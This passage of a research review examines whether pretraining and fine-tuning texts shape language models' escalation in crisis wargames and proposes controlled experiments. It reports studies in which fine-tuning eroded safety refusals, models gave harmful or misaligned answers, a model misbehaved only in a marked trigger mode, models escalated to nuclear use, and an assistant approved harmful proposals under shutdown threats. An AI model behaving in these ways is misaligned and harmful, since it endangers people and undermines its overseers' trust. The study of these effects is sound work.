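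The effect of pretraining texts can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave copies of a half-trained model different texts for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After training on example conversations, the copies given safety texts and web text refused harmful requests about equally often. The same preference training then lowered the refusal rate of the web-text copy by 32 points and that of the safety-text copy by 24. The safety-text copy's smaller drop appeared only if the safety texts came last. An escalation study should therefore test its models after every training stage.

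OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports the most discouraging result. OpenAI trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the synthetic documents from Tice and colleagues, then taught it to reason through maths and coding problems, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, good and bad documents still had the expected effects, though smaller ones. On realistic chats, the two kinds of document led to similar scores, and both often beat having no extra documents. On tasks where the model acts on its own with tools, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI used fairly few documents and added them late, so the result does not rule out an effect from adding them earlier or using more. But a crisis game of many turns is more like the tool-use tasks than like a two-option question.

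### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

Filtering has worked best against specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on one form of the test of this knowledge and lost nothing measurable in other subjects. They also resisted relearning the material over 300 million tokens of further training, but they used it well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered model from this study as their baseline.

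O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. Other teams had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. The drop from 45 to 31 per cent after removing AI texts suggests that filtering can shift a tendency somewhat, unless the weak baseline explains the drop.

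Escalation seems more like a behavioral tendency than a piece of factual knowledge. A model can answer a threat with a bigger threat without having read Thomas Schelling, and the crisis prompt provides much of what it needs to escalate, such as a list of actions that includes nuclear strikes.

### The same experiment for escalation

A version of this experiment on escalation could use the same four kinds of corpus. One would be ordinary web text, and one would leave out escalatory material. The other two would each add about 1 per cent of new documents, in which governments in a crisis escalate in one corpus and hold back in the other. Only the filtered corpus would test the corpus hypothesis itself. If the model trained on it escalates less than the one trained on ordinary web text, texts already on the web were part of the cause. The added examples of restraint would test only whether new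 writing can help, as Panda and Reddie hope.

Which texts to remove depends on which version of the claim the experiment tests. Panda and Reddie blame strategic writing and official doctrine, so a test of their version would remove books, articles and government statements on deterrence. Lamparth also blames text-based games, which would need a separate filter. Removing everything about war would cut perhaps 4 per cent of the corpus, going by the *OBELICS* count, and if the model's behaviour changed, researchers would not know which of the removed texts had caused it.

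Texts that depict escalation would be harder to find than texts about AI, which contain distinctive words. Escalation is a sequence of events, in which one side makes a threat and the other makes a bigger one, and it appears in news, history, novels, game guides and accounts of price wars. A history of the Cuban Missile Crisis mentions missiles, blockades and ultimatums whether it focuses on the threats or on the bargain that ended them. The method that O'Brien and colleagues used for part of their data would help. A word list picks out candidates and a small classifier then judges each one, using under 1 per cent of the computing that training takes. But their classifier learned from expert-labelled papers on a fairly well-defined subject. For escalation, experts would have to label passages from every genre and agree on whether, say, a naval blockade counts as escalation or as an alternative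 to it.

Removing these texts may also remove what the model knows about how crises end, because the threats and the settlement are usually in the same document. A model that has read neither might choose almost at random, which would make it look warlike in the game by Rivera and colleagues. The model trained without AI texts may have had a similar problem. On personality questions, it scored higher than the baseline for traits such as Machiavellianism. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave, which left its answers closer to chance.

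A less drastic method is to keep the documents in the data but not train the model to predict the worst parts. Minder and colleagues built their filtered model this way, excluding the tokens of harmful documents from the training loss. An escalation study could exclude only the paragraphs in which a leader escalates. The model would still learn from the settlements, and the documents would stay in the same order in every run. However, learning to predict settlements that follow threats might teach the model that threats work.

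The weak results with fiction are a reason to add short, direct documents instead. For example, one document could describe a government that faces a blockade, considers sinking a ship, decides to negotiate and explains why. Its counterpart in the other corpus would describe the same blockade and the opposite decision. A further run should add ordinary scholarship on restraint, because that is what Panda and Reddie want their colleagues to write and it may have less effect than documents written for the experiment.

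The test should hold out whole topics and response formats as well as individual questions. The textbook questions that Tice and colleagues held out cover much the same ground as their documents, and OpenAI's results show that the effect can fade as the test moves further from the training material. Researchers studying escalation might write documents only about blockades and border clashes, then test the model on cyberattacks, then ask it to describe moves in its own words, and finally have it play a full game. Some of the multiple-choice scenarios from Jensen and colleagues would suit a small model, provided that the added documents don't draw on the scholarly works behind those scenarios. The full game is also feasible, since Elbaum and Panter ran it with a model of about the same size.

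### From AI assistants to heads of state

Whether the AI results carry over to escalation depends partly on why the documents worked. The documents describe AIs, and the prompt told the model that it was an AI, so the model may have learned only that AIs in such situations choose the safe option. Deterrence texts describe states, and in a crisis game the model plays a state's leader. The match between text and role could be just as close, and the web has a lot of writing about how states behave. But a finished model is an assistant playing a leader, and it may act on what it has learned about assistants instead.

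Several results suggest that models apply what they learn about a character only to that character. Tice and colleagues trained one model on stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. It made fewer bad choices than the baseline when the prompt said that it was that entity, although its corpus also contained no AI texts, which may have helped. On the forum LessWrong, Young describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on documents about AIs that misbehave in one specially marked mode and behave well otherwise. The model learned to misbehave selectively in the same way. When Minder and colleagues wrote their comments in the third person, which most strategic writing uses, the model followed the constitution hardly better than one trained without comments.

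Some evidence supports the opposite view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the assistant built from the model. A readiness to threaten, learned from writing about generals and presidents, could in principle become part of the assistant's character too, though no one has shown that it does.

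The right answer is also less clear in a crisis than in the AI questions, which were designed to have an obvious good option. GPT-5.2 picked the bad option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to act as a misaligned AI. A nuclear threat may be reckless or may prevent a war, and experts disagree about which. Post-training that teaches a model to avoid obvious wrongs might barely change how it acts in a crisis, so an escalatory disposition could survive better than the tendencies that Tice and colleagues measured.

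Researchers could test the analogy by training one model on documents about states that hold back and another on documents about AI advisers who recommend holding back. They would then put each model through the same crises twice, once as a head of state and once as an AI adviser. If each model's behavior changes only in the role its documents described, it has learned how a particular character behaves. If both models change in both roles, they have learned something closer to a general disposition.

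## Further training on hawkish, diplomatic or pacifist texts

Instead of pretraining a new model for every corpus, it is cheaper to take copies of an existing open model and train one further on hawkish texts, one on diplomatic texts and one on pacifist texts. If the copies then act differently in the same crises, the extra texts are the likely reason. No known published study has trained models this way and measured escalation between states. The closest studies used texts on military doctrine, ecology, animal welfare and party politics.

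### How continued pretraining works

Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token, as before, but on a chosen corpus. Because the model can already write, a few million tokens may be enough to change how it writes about one subject.

When a model is fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs, it reads the question, but the algorithm usually counts only its errors on the answer. A pair with a 74-token answer therefore trains the model on 74 tokens, while a 2,000-token report used in continued pretraining trains it on about 2,000. The pairs also show the model exactly how an assistant should reply. A document shows only what people write about a subject, and the model has to apply that to its own advice. Under the corpus hypothesis, models learned escalation from documents, so continued pretraining is the closer test.

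Adjusting all of a large model's numbers takes a lot of memory, so many researchers train a low-rank adapter instead. A model stores most of its numbers in large matrices. The researchers freeze each matrix W and learn a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. An adapter of this size can shift a model's behaviour but may be too small to store a large body of knowledge. If an adapter trained on hawkish texts had no effect, researchers would need to repeat the training with all the model's numbers free to change before concluding that such texts don't matter.

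A model trained only on naval history also starts to lose what it learned earlier. To prevent this, researchers mix ordinary text into the new corpus, a method called replay. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained all 8 billion parameters of the open model Qwen3-8B-Base on about 107 million tokens of US military doctrine and government documents, plus 10 million tokens of ordinary web text. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about defence rose from 72 to 79 per cent, and its average on general tests fell by only a point.

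Park and colleagues tested knowledge, not escalation, and their corpus is not hawkish, since much of what armed forces publish concerns procedures and administration. But they plan to release their models to approved researchers, who could then test the versions from before and after this training on the same crisis scenarios. That would be a quick first look at how doctrine affects a model, although it could not separate the effect of doctrine from the effect of further training on any text.

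### The corpora and the doses

Pacifist and diplomatic texts both favour peace, but a pacifist text argues that force is wrong, while a diplomatic history explains how people settle disputes and may take no view on whether force is ever right. Merging them into one "peaceful" corpus would make it impossible to tell which kind of text caused any effect. These invented examples all concern the same naval blockade.

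| Corpus | Main claim | Example document |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Threats and force protect a state, and yielding invites further demands. | An op-ed arguing that the navy should have sunk the first ship, because the blockading state seized two ports once nobody resisted. |
| Diplomatic | Rivals can settle disputes, and certain methods work. | A history of how a neutral state's envoys traded an end to the blockade for fishing rights and drafted a statement that let both leaders claim success. |
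| Pacifist | Killing is wrong, whatever it achieves. | An essay by a former officer on refusing an order to fire on the blockading ships, even though the blockade was illegal. |

To tell hawks from doves, survey researchers can use the four statements in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026): that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests, that a country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics, that it should do everything in its power, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states, and that force is never justified. Labellers could record which of these a document supports, which would separate hawkish texts from pacifist ones. A history of a negotiation might support none of the four, so labellers would also have to record whether the text describes how the parties reached a settlement.

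*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) collects draft resolutions, votes and speeches from the United Nations Security Council between 1994 and 2024, which could serve as a starting point for the diplomatic corpus. The material would need sorting, because delegates often use their speeches to accuse one another and some resolutions authorise force. UN documents are also written in a very different style from op-eds. A single language model could rewrite the texts for all three corpora into the same mix of genres and lengths, so that differences between the fine-tuned copies don't come merely from differences in style.

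Each copy of the model could train on 40 million tokens. Hawkish, diplomatic or pacifist texts would make up 1, 10 or 50 per cent of them, and ordinary web text would make up the rest. The total would stay fixed so that copies given more of the hawkish, diplomatic or pacifist texts don't also train for longer. Three corpora at three proportions make nine copies, and a tenth would train only on ordinary text. Training each copy three times with different random seeds would take 30 runs, which is feasible with adapters on a model of this size.

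The experiment should start from a base model, and every copy should then get the same post-training and be tested both before and after it. The model should also escalate fairly often to begin with, because if it almost never does, there is little escalation for the diplomatic and pacifist texts to reduce.

All copies need the same prompts, settings, number of runs and opponent, which should be a fixed model without the further training. Jensen and colleagues note that in Payne's games a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. If two hawkish copies played each other, a slight increase in threats could escalate into nuclear war and make a small change in disposition look enormous. The models' answers may also depend on what the test appears to be for, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates.

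### What each explanation predicts

The corpus hypothesis includes two claims, that writing on restraint is scarce and that public doctrine is misleading. These claims lead to different predictions, as do the rival explanations.

| Explanation | Hawkish texts | Diplomatic texts | Pacifist texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing on restraint is scarce | Little change, as the model has already read plenty of this | Clear fall in escalation, even at low doses | Fall, mostly in strikes |
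| Public doctrine misrepresents leaders | More threats but few more strikes | Fall only if the texts include private deliberations | Little change |
| Post-training sets the level of restraint | Base models escalate more, but the same post-training removes the difference | Base models escalate less, but the difference again disappears | As for diplomatic texts |
| The game drives escalation | Little change | More offers, but only where the rules reward them | Little change |

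If the hawkish copies didn't change, the result would fit two explanations. The diplomatic copies are more informative. If a modest number of texts on settlements clearly reduced escalation, and the reduction lasted through post-training, that would be evidence against the idea that the game alone causes the escalation.

Diplomatic texts offer alternatives to force, but only pacifist texts rule it out. This difference should be clearest in scenarios where talks have already failed and the model must either strike or give in. A copy trained on diplomatic histories might well strike, because it has learned a lot about bargaining but nothing about what to do without it. A copy trained on pacifist essays should give in. Earlier in a crisis, the pacifist copy could be the more escalatory of the two, because a pacifist may have no objection to sanctions and ultimatums, which Rivera and colleagues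 score as escalation. The test should also let the models write their own moves, since a menu of only "negotiate" and "attack" can't show whether a copy has learned to trade fishing rights for an open port.

### Ecological texts and decisions under pressure

The experiment with the most similar design concerns ecosystems. In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) wanted models to avoid irreversible damage to nature even when someone pressed them to cause it. They had a language model rewrite 934 research papers as short documents about how people and AI systems depend on living things. The documents contain facts and cases but no statements about what is right. Including replay text, the training mixture was 12 million tokens, and training one adapter took hours on a few graphics processors.

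In the main test, a model had to meet a quota by drawing on a harmful or a harmless source. The prompts had six levels of pressure, from a neutral request up to threats to shut the model down and orders to ignore side effects. Llama-3.3-70B made 70 harmful decisions out of 300 before the training, all at the two highest levels, and none afterwards. Qwen3.6-27B, trained on an earlier version of the corpus, went from 105 harmful decisions to 3.

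The results were weaker on a second test, in which the models picked from a fixed list. At the highest pressure, Llama chose a harmful option in every scenario that involved irreversible damage before training, and in 64 per cent of them afterwards. Phi-4, another open model, improved from 52 harmful decisions to 6 on the quota test but failed all of these scenarios at the highest pressure both before and after training. A third model improved a lot on the list but only a little on the quotas. An escalation study that used only one format could therefore report a success or a failure that the other format would contradict.

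To check whether any thoughtful prose would have the same effect, Northen and Wang wrote a control corpus that matched the ecological texts in number, length, style and pattern of reasoning but had no living things in it. They used it only on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and tested how often the model found an option that was good for everyone. The untrained model found one in 22 of 40 scenarios, the copy trained on ecological texts in 33 and the copy trained on the control corpus in 17, so the content evidently mattered. But each figure comes from one training run, and the larger models had no control, so part of Llama's improvement could have come from further training of any kind.

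Their most realistic test most closely resembles a crisis. Qwen3.6-27B played a risk analyst at an insurer and reviewed 27 bad development proposals, which described the site without naming the ecological harm. Without pressure, the original model declined 99 per cent of the time. When told that it would be shut down unless it approved enough financing, it declined only 16 per cent of the time. The trained copy declined 74 per cent of the time without pressure and 72 per cent with it. The training mainly made the model's caution more resistant to pressure, which is desirable in a model facing a deadline in a nuclear crisis. A test without pressure would not have shown this. The training also made the model somewhat too cautious about sound proposals and difficult trade-offs. Language models acting as judges flagged over-caution in about one in ten of the trained copy's responses to these,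 compared with one in thirty of the original's.

The study's title goes beyond what the experiment tested. Northen and Wang argue that facts about dependence hold up under pressure and ethical statements do not, but they trained no copy of the model on ethical texts. Training one copy on diplomatic texts and another on pacifist texts would make that comparison possible for escalation, since diplomatic histories mostly cover what worked and pacifist essays cover what is right.

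### Documents compared with questions and answers

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic reports that linked concern for animals with good results, and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs with compassionate answers. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the first copy scored 77 per cent and the second scored 40 per cent.

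Then they trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48 and 42 per cent, and after 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7, a difference that chance could easily explain. The copy trained on pairs finished with a higher score than it had before the unrelated training, so the test must partly measure the ability to write a full answer, which has little to do with compassion.

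The comparison is also uneven, because the documents provided 5.12 million tokens of training and the answers only 0.19 million. This difference could explain the documents' initial lead, but it makes the later loss more worrying, since even 27 times as much training gave no lasting advantage. Tice and colleagues found that the effect lasted much better when the documents were part of pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, suspect that the order of training matters. That is a good reason to start an escalation study from a base model.

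They also had three language models write the documents, using the same template. Training on documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a score of 47 per cent, against 37 for Grok and 38 for Claude Haiku. The same Gemini model graded the answers, so it may have given higher scores to a style like its own. If different models wrote the hawkish and the diplomatic texts, a difference between the trained copies could come from the writers rather than the texts' stance.

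### Partisan texts

The classic study of this kind is about party politics. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts from news sites and from Reddit, and gave two early language models further training on each of the six corpora. They then scored the models' responses to 62 political statements on scales from −10 to 10. The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning texts and right after training on right-leaning ones.

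Further training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved the model RoBERTa's score on social questions from 2.97 (moderately conservative) to −3.03 (moderately liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On social questions, the Reddit corpora moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on average and the news corpora by 0.64. Scholarship on deterrence reads more like news than like Reddit, so its effect may be modest too. Using more text and repeating it more often did not push RoBERTa towards the extremes, which suggests that the effect of a corpus levels off with more training. However, RoBERTa is a 2019 model that fills in missing words, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

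In a successor study, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on only 200 economics questions with left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced answers, all in dry academic prose. The models also moved in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday preferences. Putting five of the examples in a prompt instead reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects.

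The shift extended to political violence. Asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the model trained on left-leaning answers wrote that redistributing power "typically requires the credible threat or actuality of violence". That question invited an extreme answer, but on 85 prompts probing hard-left views, the model's extremity score also rose from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of the model trained on right-leaning answers rose nearly as much on the same prompts, to 0.31. Much of the increase therefore looks like a general loosening of restraint rather than a political conviction.

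A hawkish corpus could therefore make a model escalate by leading it to imitate a type of author. A model trained on hundreds of hawkish op-eds may start to write like the people who produce them, with their views on taxes and policing as well as on blockades. Researchers could check this by asking the hawkish copies about taxes. Replay, the ordinary assistant data mixed into the training set, also affects the results. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of it, the leftward shift shrank by about half, and the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten categories. Two studies with the same number of hawkish tokens but different amounts of replay could get very different results.

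### A de-escalation corpus that taught confrontation

In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of 1,500 real encounters between police and civilians, about 4.7 million tokens, to help officers practise calming people down. They fine-tuned five small models on the transcripts and had each play the civilian. When an officer shouted at the civilian to stop resisting, Qwen 2.5's reply before fine-tuning was "Please calm down. I am not resisting." After fine-tuning, its reply was "Get off me! I didn't do nothing!"

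A model trained on a collection about de-escalation became more confrontational because it learned the lines of the person who needed calming. This is a success for a training simulator, and judges found the new replies far more realistic. But a diplomatic corpus carries the same risk, because negotiation transcripts include the threats each side made before it compromised, and a model may learn those as well as the compromise. Summaries that explain why a leader gave way are probably safer than raw transcripts.

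A model that learns to talk like a negotiator may not act like one, either. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) fine-tuned models on human negotiations from the board game Diplomacy, and their conversational tactics became more like those of human players. Reassurance, which matters a great deal in a crisis, was among the harder tactics to teach. The results concern what the models wrote to other players, and Diplomacy players often negotiate politely and then attack.

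### Would a pacifist model stay pacifist?

In his article for Carnegie Council, Lamparth writes that developers could use existing methods to train a model to tend towards pacifism, but could not guarantee that it would be pacifist for every input. A few words of meaningless text or a carefully constructed scenario could be enough to make it escalate.

The experiments mostly support this. Northen and Wang told their AI risk analyst to sound environmentally responsible but decide on the numbers alone, and threatened to shut it down. The trained copy still declined 53 per cent of the bad proposals, compared with 4 per cent for the original model, so the tendency was strong but failed about half the time. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as going from "apparent pacifist to nuclear hawk" once its games had a deadline. Its restraint had made it lose every game without a deadline, and it won 75 per cent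 of the games with one.

None of this is evidence against the corpus hypothesis, which is about how often models escalate across many situations, not whether they ever do. It does limit what Panda and Reddie's proposal could achieve. More writing on restraint might make escalation rarer, but a government could not rely on it to prevent escalation in a critical case. The experiment should therefore test the pacifist copies under deadlines, under orders to win and with hostile prompts, and report those results separately from the average.

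### Shifting a tendency and explaining where it came from

Even if further training on these texts changed the models' tendency to escalate exactly as predicted, it would not show that the tendency originally came from such texts. The models might have learned to escalate from text-based games or from post-training and still respond to further training on diplomatic history.

The experiment also differs from ordinary training in concentration. At its highest dose, half of the tokens would be hawkish, while a hundred strategy books in a 24-trillion-token corpus make up one token in 1.6 million. We could therefore infer little about the effect of those books from an effect at the highest dose.

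Defenders of the hypothesis can best reply with an experiment that uses small doses and realistic proportions. Suppose that writing about war makes up 4 per cent of ordinary web text, as the *OBELICS* count suggests. Researchers could keep it at 4 per cent of the 40 million tokens, or 1.6 million, and change only how the crises in it turn out. If 70 per cent of the crises in ordinary text escalate, one corpus would keep that proportion and others would lower it to 50 or 30 per cent. If the hypothesis is right, training on the natural mix should barely change how much the model escalates, and each reduction in the proportion of escalating crises should lower it a little further.

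The slope then gives a rough idea of how much of the escalation the skew could explain. If going from 70 to 30 per cent lowered the rate of escalation from 20 to 16 per cent, each 10 points of skew would account for 1 point of escalation. Balancing the corpus at 50 per cent would remove 2 of the 20 points, and something else would have to explain the other 18. Small doses matter because Feng and colleagues saw the effect level off, so a slope measured only between zero and a huge dose would understate the effect near the natural proportion.

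Finding the natural proportion requires sorting and counting training texts. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used language models to classify documents from open training corpora as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, based on their wording, their positions and the issues they covered. A similar prompt could sort passages about crises by outcome. The study also found that models' political stances tend to match those that dominate their training data. A corpus hypothesis for politics would predict this correlation, but it doesn't show that the data caused the stances, because models that share training data may also have other things in common.

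This evidence makes the hypothesis more credible but does not prove it. The slope comes from 1.6 million tokens added at the end of training, whereas the original model had already been trained on perhaps a trillion tokens about war. Late texts may have more influence because they are recent, or less because so much text came before them. Even if the way crises turn out in the latest training texts affects a model's behavior, its original tendencies could have another cause.

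The reply also works only for the broad version of the claim, which blames writing about war in general. Panda and Reddie blame a much smaller canon of texts by strategists and officials. A hundred strategy books make up about one token in 1.6 million of the pretraining data, so their proportional share of a 40-million-token run would be 25 tokens, about one sentence. No continued-pretraining experiment can test the canon's influence with so little text. Researchers would have to remove the canon from the data before pretraining, or trace a model's choices back to individual documents.

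## Separating what a corpus teaches from the side effects of more training

A model may escalate more after training on hawkish texts without having learned to be hawkish. Training on almost any text can make a model less capable, less cautious or worse at following instructions, and each of these changes can affect its choices in a crisis.

The figures below are invented. A model answers multiple-choice questions about crises, each with five options, two of them nuclear. Its escalation rate is the share of answers that pick a nuclear option. Copies of the model then get equal amounts of training on different texts. The control corpus covers warships, ports and missiles in the same genres as the other texts but is neutral on the use of force.

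| Training | Escalation rate | Change from untrained model | Change from control copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | – |
| Control corpus | 26% | +6 | – |
| Hawkish texts | 31% | +11 | +5 |
| Pacifist texts | 24% | +4 | −2 |

Both copies became more warlike than the untrained model, but so did the control copy, which rose by 6 points after training on text that contained nothing for or against force. Relative to the control, the hawkish content added 5 points and the pacifist content removed 2. Comparing the pacifist copy only with the untrained model would wrongly suggest that pacifist writing backfires.

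Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, treat the choice of training data like a treatment in a medical trial. They write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow from choice a. In that notation, the hawkish result splits into two parts:

Y(hawkish) − Y(none) = [Y(hawkish) − Y(control)] + [Y(control) − Y(none)]

11 = 5 + 6

The 5 points are the content effect. The parts always add up to the total, but the 5 points reflect content alone only if the hawkish and control corpora have the same side effects. Researchers therefore need to know the side effects to choose a good control corpus.

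### Lost ability and unusable answers

If further training has left a model unable to follow a long briefing, it will answer partly at random, and a random choice among the five options is nuclear 40 per cent of the time. Suppose three in ten of the control copy's answers became random and the rest were still nuclear 20 per cent of the time. Its overall rate of nuclear choices would be 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 per cent, which would explain the whole 6-point rise without any change in the model's disposition to escalate.

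In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to make models misbehave, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour and for science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Ministral-3-14B showed the largest increase in bad behaviour and also lost 6.7 points of ability, so part of the increase may be incompetence. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability, 5.9 points, but its bad behaviour rose less than half as much. Lost ability is therefore a confound, but it is unlikely to explain all of the increase in bad behaviour.

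The share of coherent answers also fell, by up to 27 points in one model. Domingues and colleagues left the incoherent answers out of their behaviour scores, which is reasonable, but the remaining answers may not be typical.

After fine-tuning, a model can also keep its knowledge but stop answering in the required form. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on school science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then gave one-letter replies to open questions about dangerous activities. Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these letters unsafe. A model that judges free-form crisis moves could likewise mistake a garbled move for an aggressive one.

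Training on op-eds might cause the opposite problem, with the model writing an essay when the test requires a letter. Suppose 20 of 100 answers escalate, and 20 of the restrained answers turn into essays because restraint takes more explaining. If the scoring program discards the essays, the escalation rate rises from 20 per cent to 25 per cent (20 of 80), although the model is no more willing to escalate than before.

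Researchers should therefore keep unusable answers in the total as a separate category. They also need to decide in advance whether a refusal to advise a government counts as restraint. Domingues and colleagues counted refusals as good behaviour when the prompt invited something harmful, and excluded them when the answer had to be compared with a correct one. It would also help to ask a few comprehension questions in the same format, such as which of the five options uses the least force. If a copy often gets those wrong, its choices in the crisis questions mean little.

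### Worn-down safety training

Further training, even on harmless data, can easily weaken the caution that developers add in post-training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two assistants with one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of harmless instructions and answers. On 330 harmful requests, the share of replies that received the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

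If GPT-5.2's restraint in crisis games comes from RLHF, as Payne suspects, then further training on tax law might make it more willing to use nuclear weapons. This is speculative because these tests concern refusals of dangerous requests, and restraint in a crisis could weaken faster than refusals do, more slowly, or not at all.

Later work found that the damage depends on how new the training text is to the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small Llama model on human-written answers to ordinary questions and another on the model's own answers to the same questions. The second copy ended up much less harmful than the first, so the mechanics of training were not the main cause of the damage. An escalation study could include a similar copy, trained on neutral documents written by the model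 itself.

The damage can also reverse as training continues. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on tasks such as school mathematics, safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Two larger models finished about as safe as they began, and a smaller one finished safer. Researchers who stopped after one pass could therefore report the opposite side effect from those who stopped after five, even with the same texts, so an escalation study should test every copy at several points during training.

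Subtracting the control copy's result removes this confound only if both corpora weaken caution equally. Hawkish texts may weaken it more because they discuss killing approvingly. This is another reason to start from a base model, which has no safety training to weaken. Researchers who start from a finished assistant, which is cheaper, should at least test every copy on harmful requests as well as on crises.

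### Military words, prose style and familiar scenarios

Fine-tuning a model on a million words about missiles may make it assign a higher probability to the word "missile" everywhere, including in a list of options. Northen and Wang's control corpus would not have revealed this effect, because it matched the ecological texts in style but not in subject. For escalation, the control corpus should mention the same weapons, places and manoeuvres as the hawkish texts.

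In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found that training on text that merely describes violence can make a model's answers worse. They trained models on 1,000 acceptable questions and answers about risky or violent acts, such as soldiers fighting or animals leaping from cliffs. After this training, Qwen3-8B's share of bad answers to questions about people's physical safety rose from 6.3 to 17.0 per cent.

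Llama-3-8B's share of bad answers rose less, from 20.9 to 27.2 per cent. But when Bakman and colleagues trained copies of it on animal breeding or on sharing research data, the share fell to 11.7 and 10.4 per cent. Measured against those copies instead of the original model, the texts about risk and violence raised the share by about 16 points rather than 6. A control can therefore increase the estimated effect of a corpus as well as reduce it, although these copies were not designed as controls and their texts differed in more than violence.

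In their privacy experiment, Bakman and colleagues found the 20 words in the questions that most strongly triggered the learned behaviour, and rewrote the questions without them. Bad answers became less common but stayed well above the original level, so vocabulary accounted for only part of the effect. Researchers could reword crisis scenarios the same way, writing "ships closed the harbour to trade" instead of "naval blockade".

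The effect of military vocabulary is a side effect under some versions of the corpus hypothesis but not others. If models escalate because they have read so much about weapons and threats, regardless of what the authors recommended, vocabulary may be part of how the corpus causes escalation, and a military control corpus would remove part of the effect being tested. The best solution is to add a second control corpus in the same style but about an unrelated subject, such as commercial fishing. The difference between the two control copies would measure the effect of the military subject, and readers could decide whether to count it as part of the corpus's effect.

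The effects of a training text's style can also be mistaken for effects of its content. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model no longer resisted the second round.

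Hawkish op-eds tend to be short and decisive, while diplomatic histories are long and heavily qualified. A copy of the model trained on the histories might reason longer before choosing and escalate less for that reason alone. Matching the two corpora on genre and length removes most of this effect. A stricter test would swap the styles, putting hawkish arguments in long histories and diplomatic ones in short op-eds. If the copy trained on hawkish histories then escalated less, style would be the likely cause.

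When the test overlaps with the corpus, the effect is real but may be limited to situations like those in the texts. Domingues and colleagues sorted their test questions into 15 subjects and dropped those that matched a model's training data. For example, they did not ask a model trained on insecure code about malware. They did not report a rate for any behaviour with fewer than 100 questions left.

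In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) show that it can matter a lot how closely the training data resembles the test questions. On a test about harm, deception and power, training on insecure code caused significant misbehaviour in 28 per cent of their combinations of model and seed. Training on reckless medical advice, which is much closer to questions about harming people, caused it in all 12 models.

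### Narrow texts with broad effects

Using a neutral control corpus cannot remove every unwanted effect from the comparison. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves and arguments for wiping out humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. A copy trained on secure code did not behave this way, so the insecurity of the code evidently mattered.

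Schreiber and Goldstein report that 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Other narrow data can have larger effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of prompts on other subjects.

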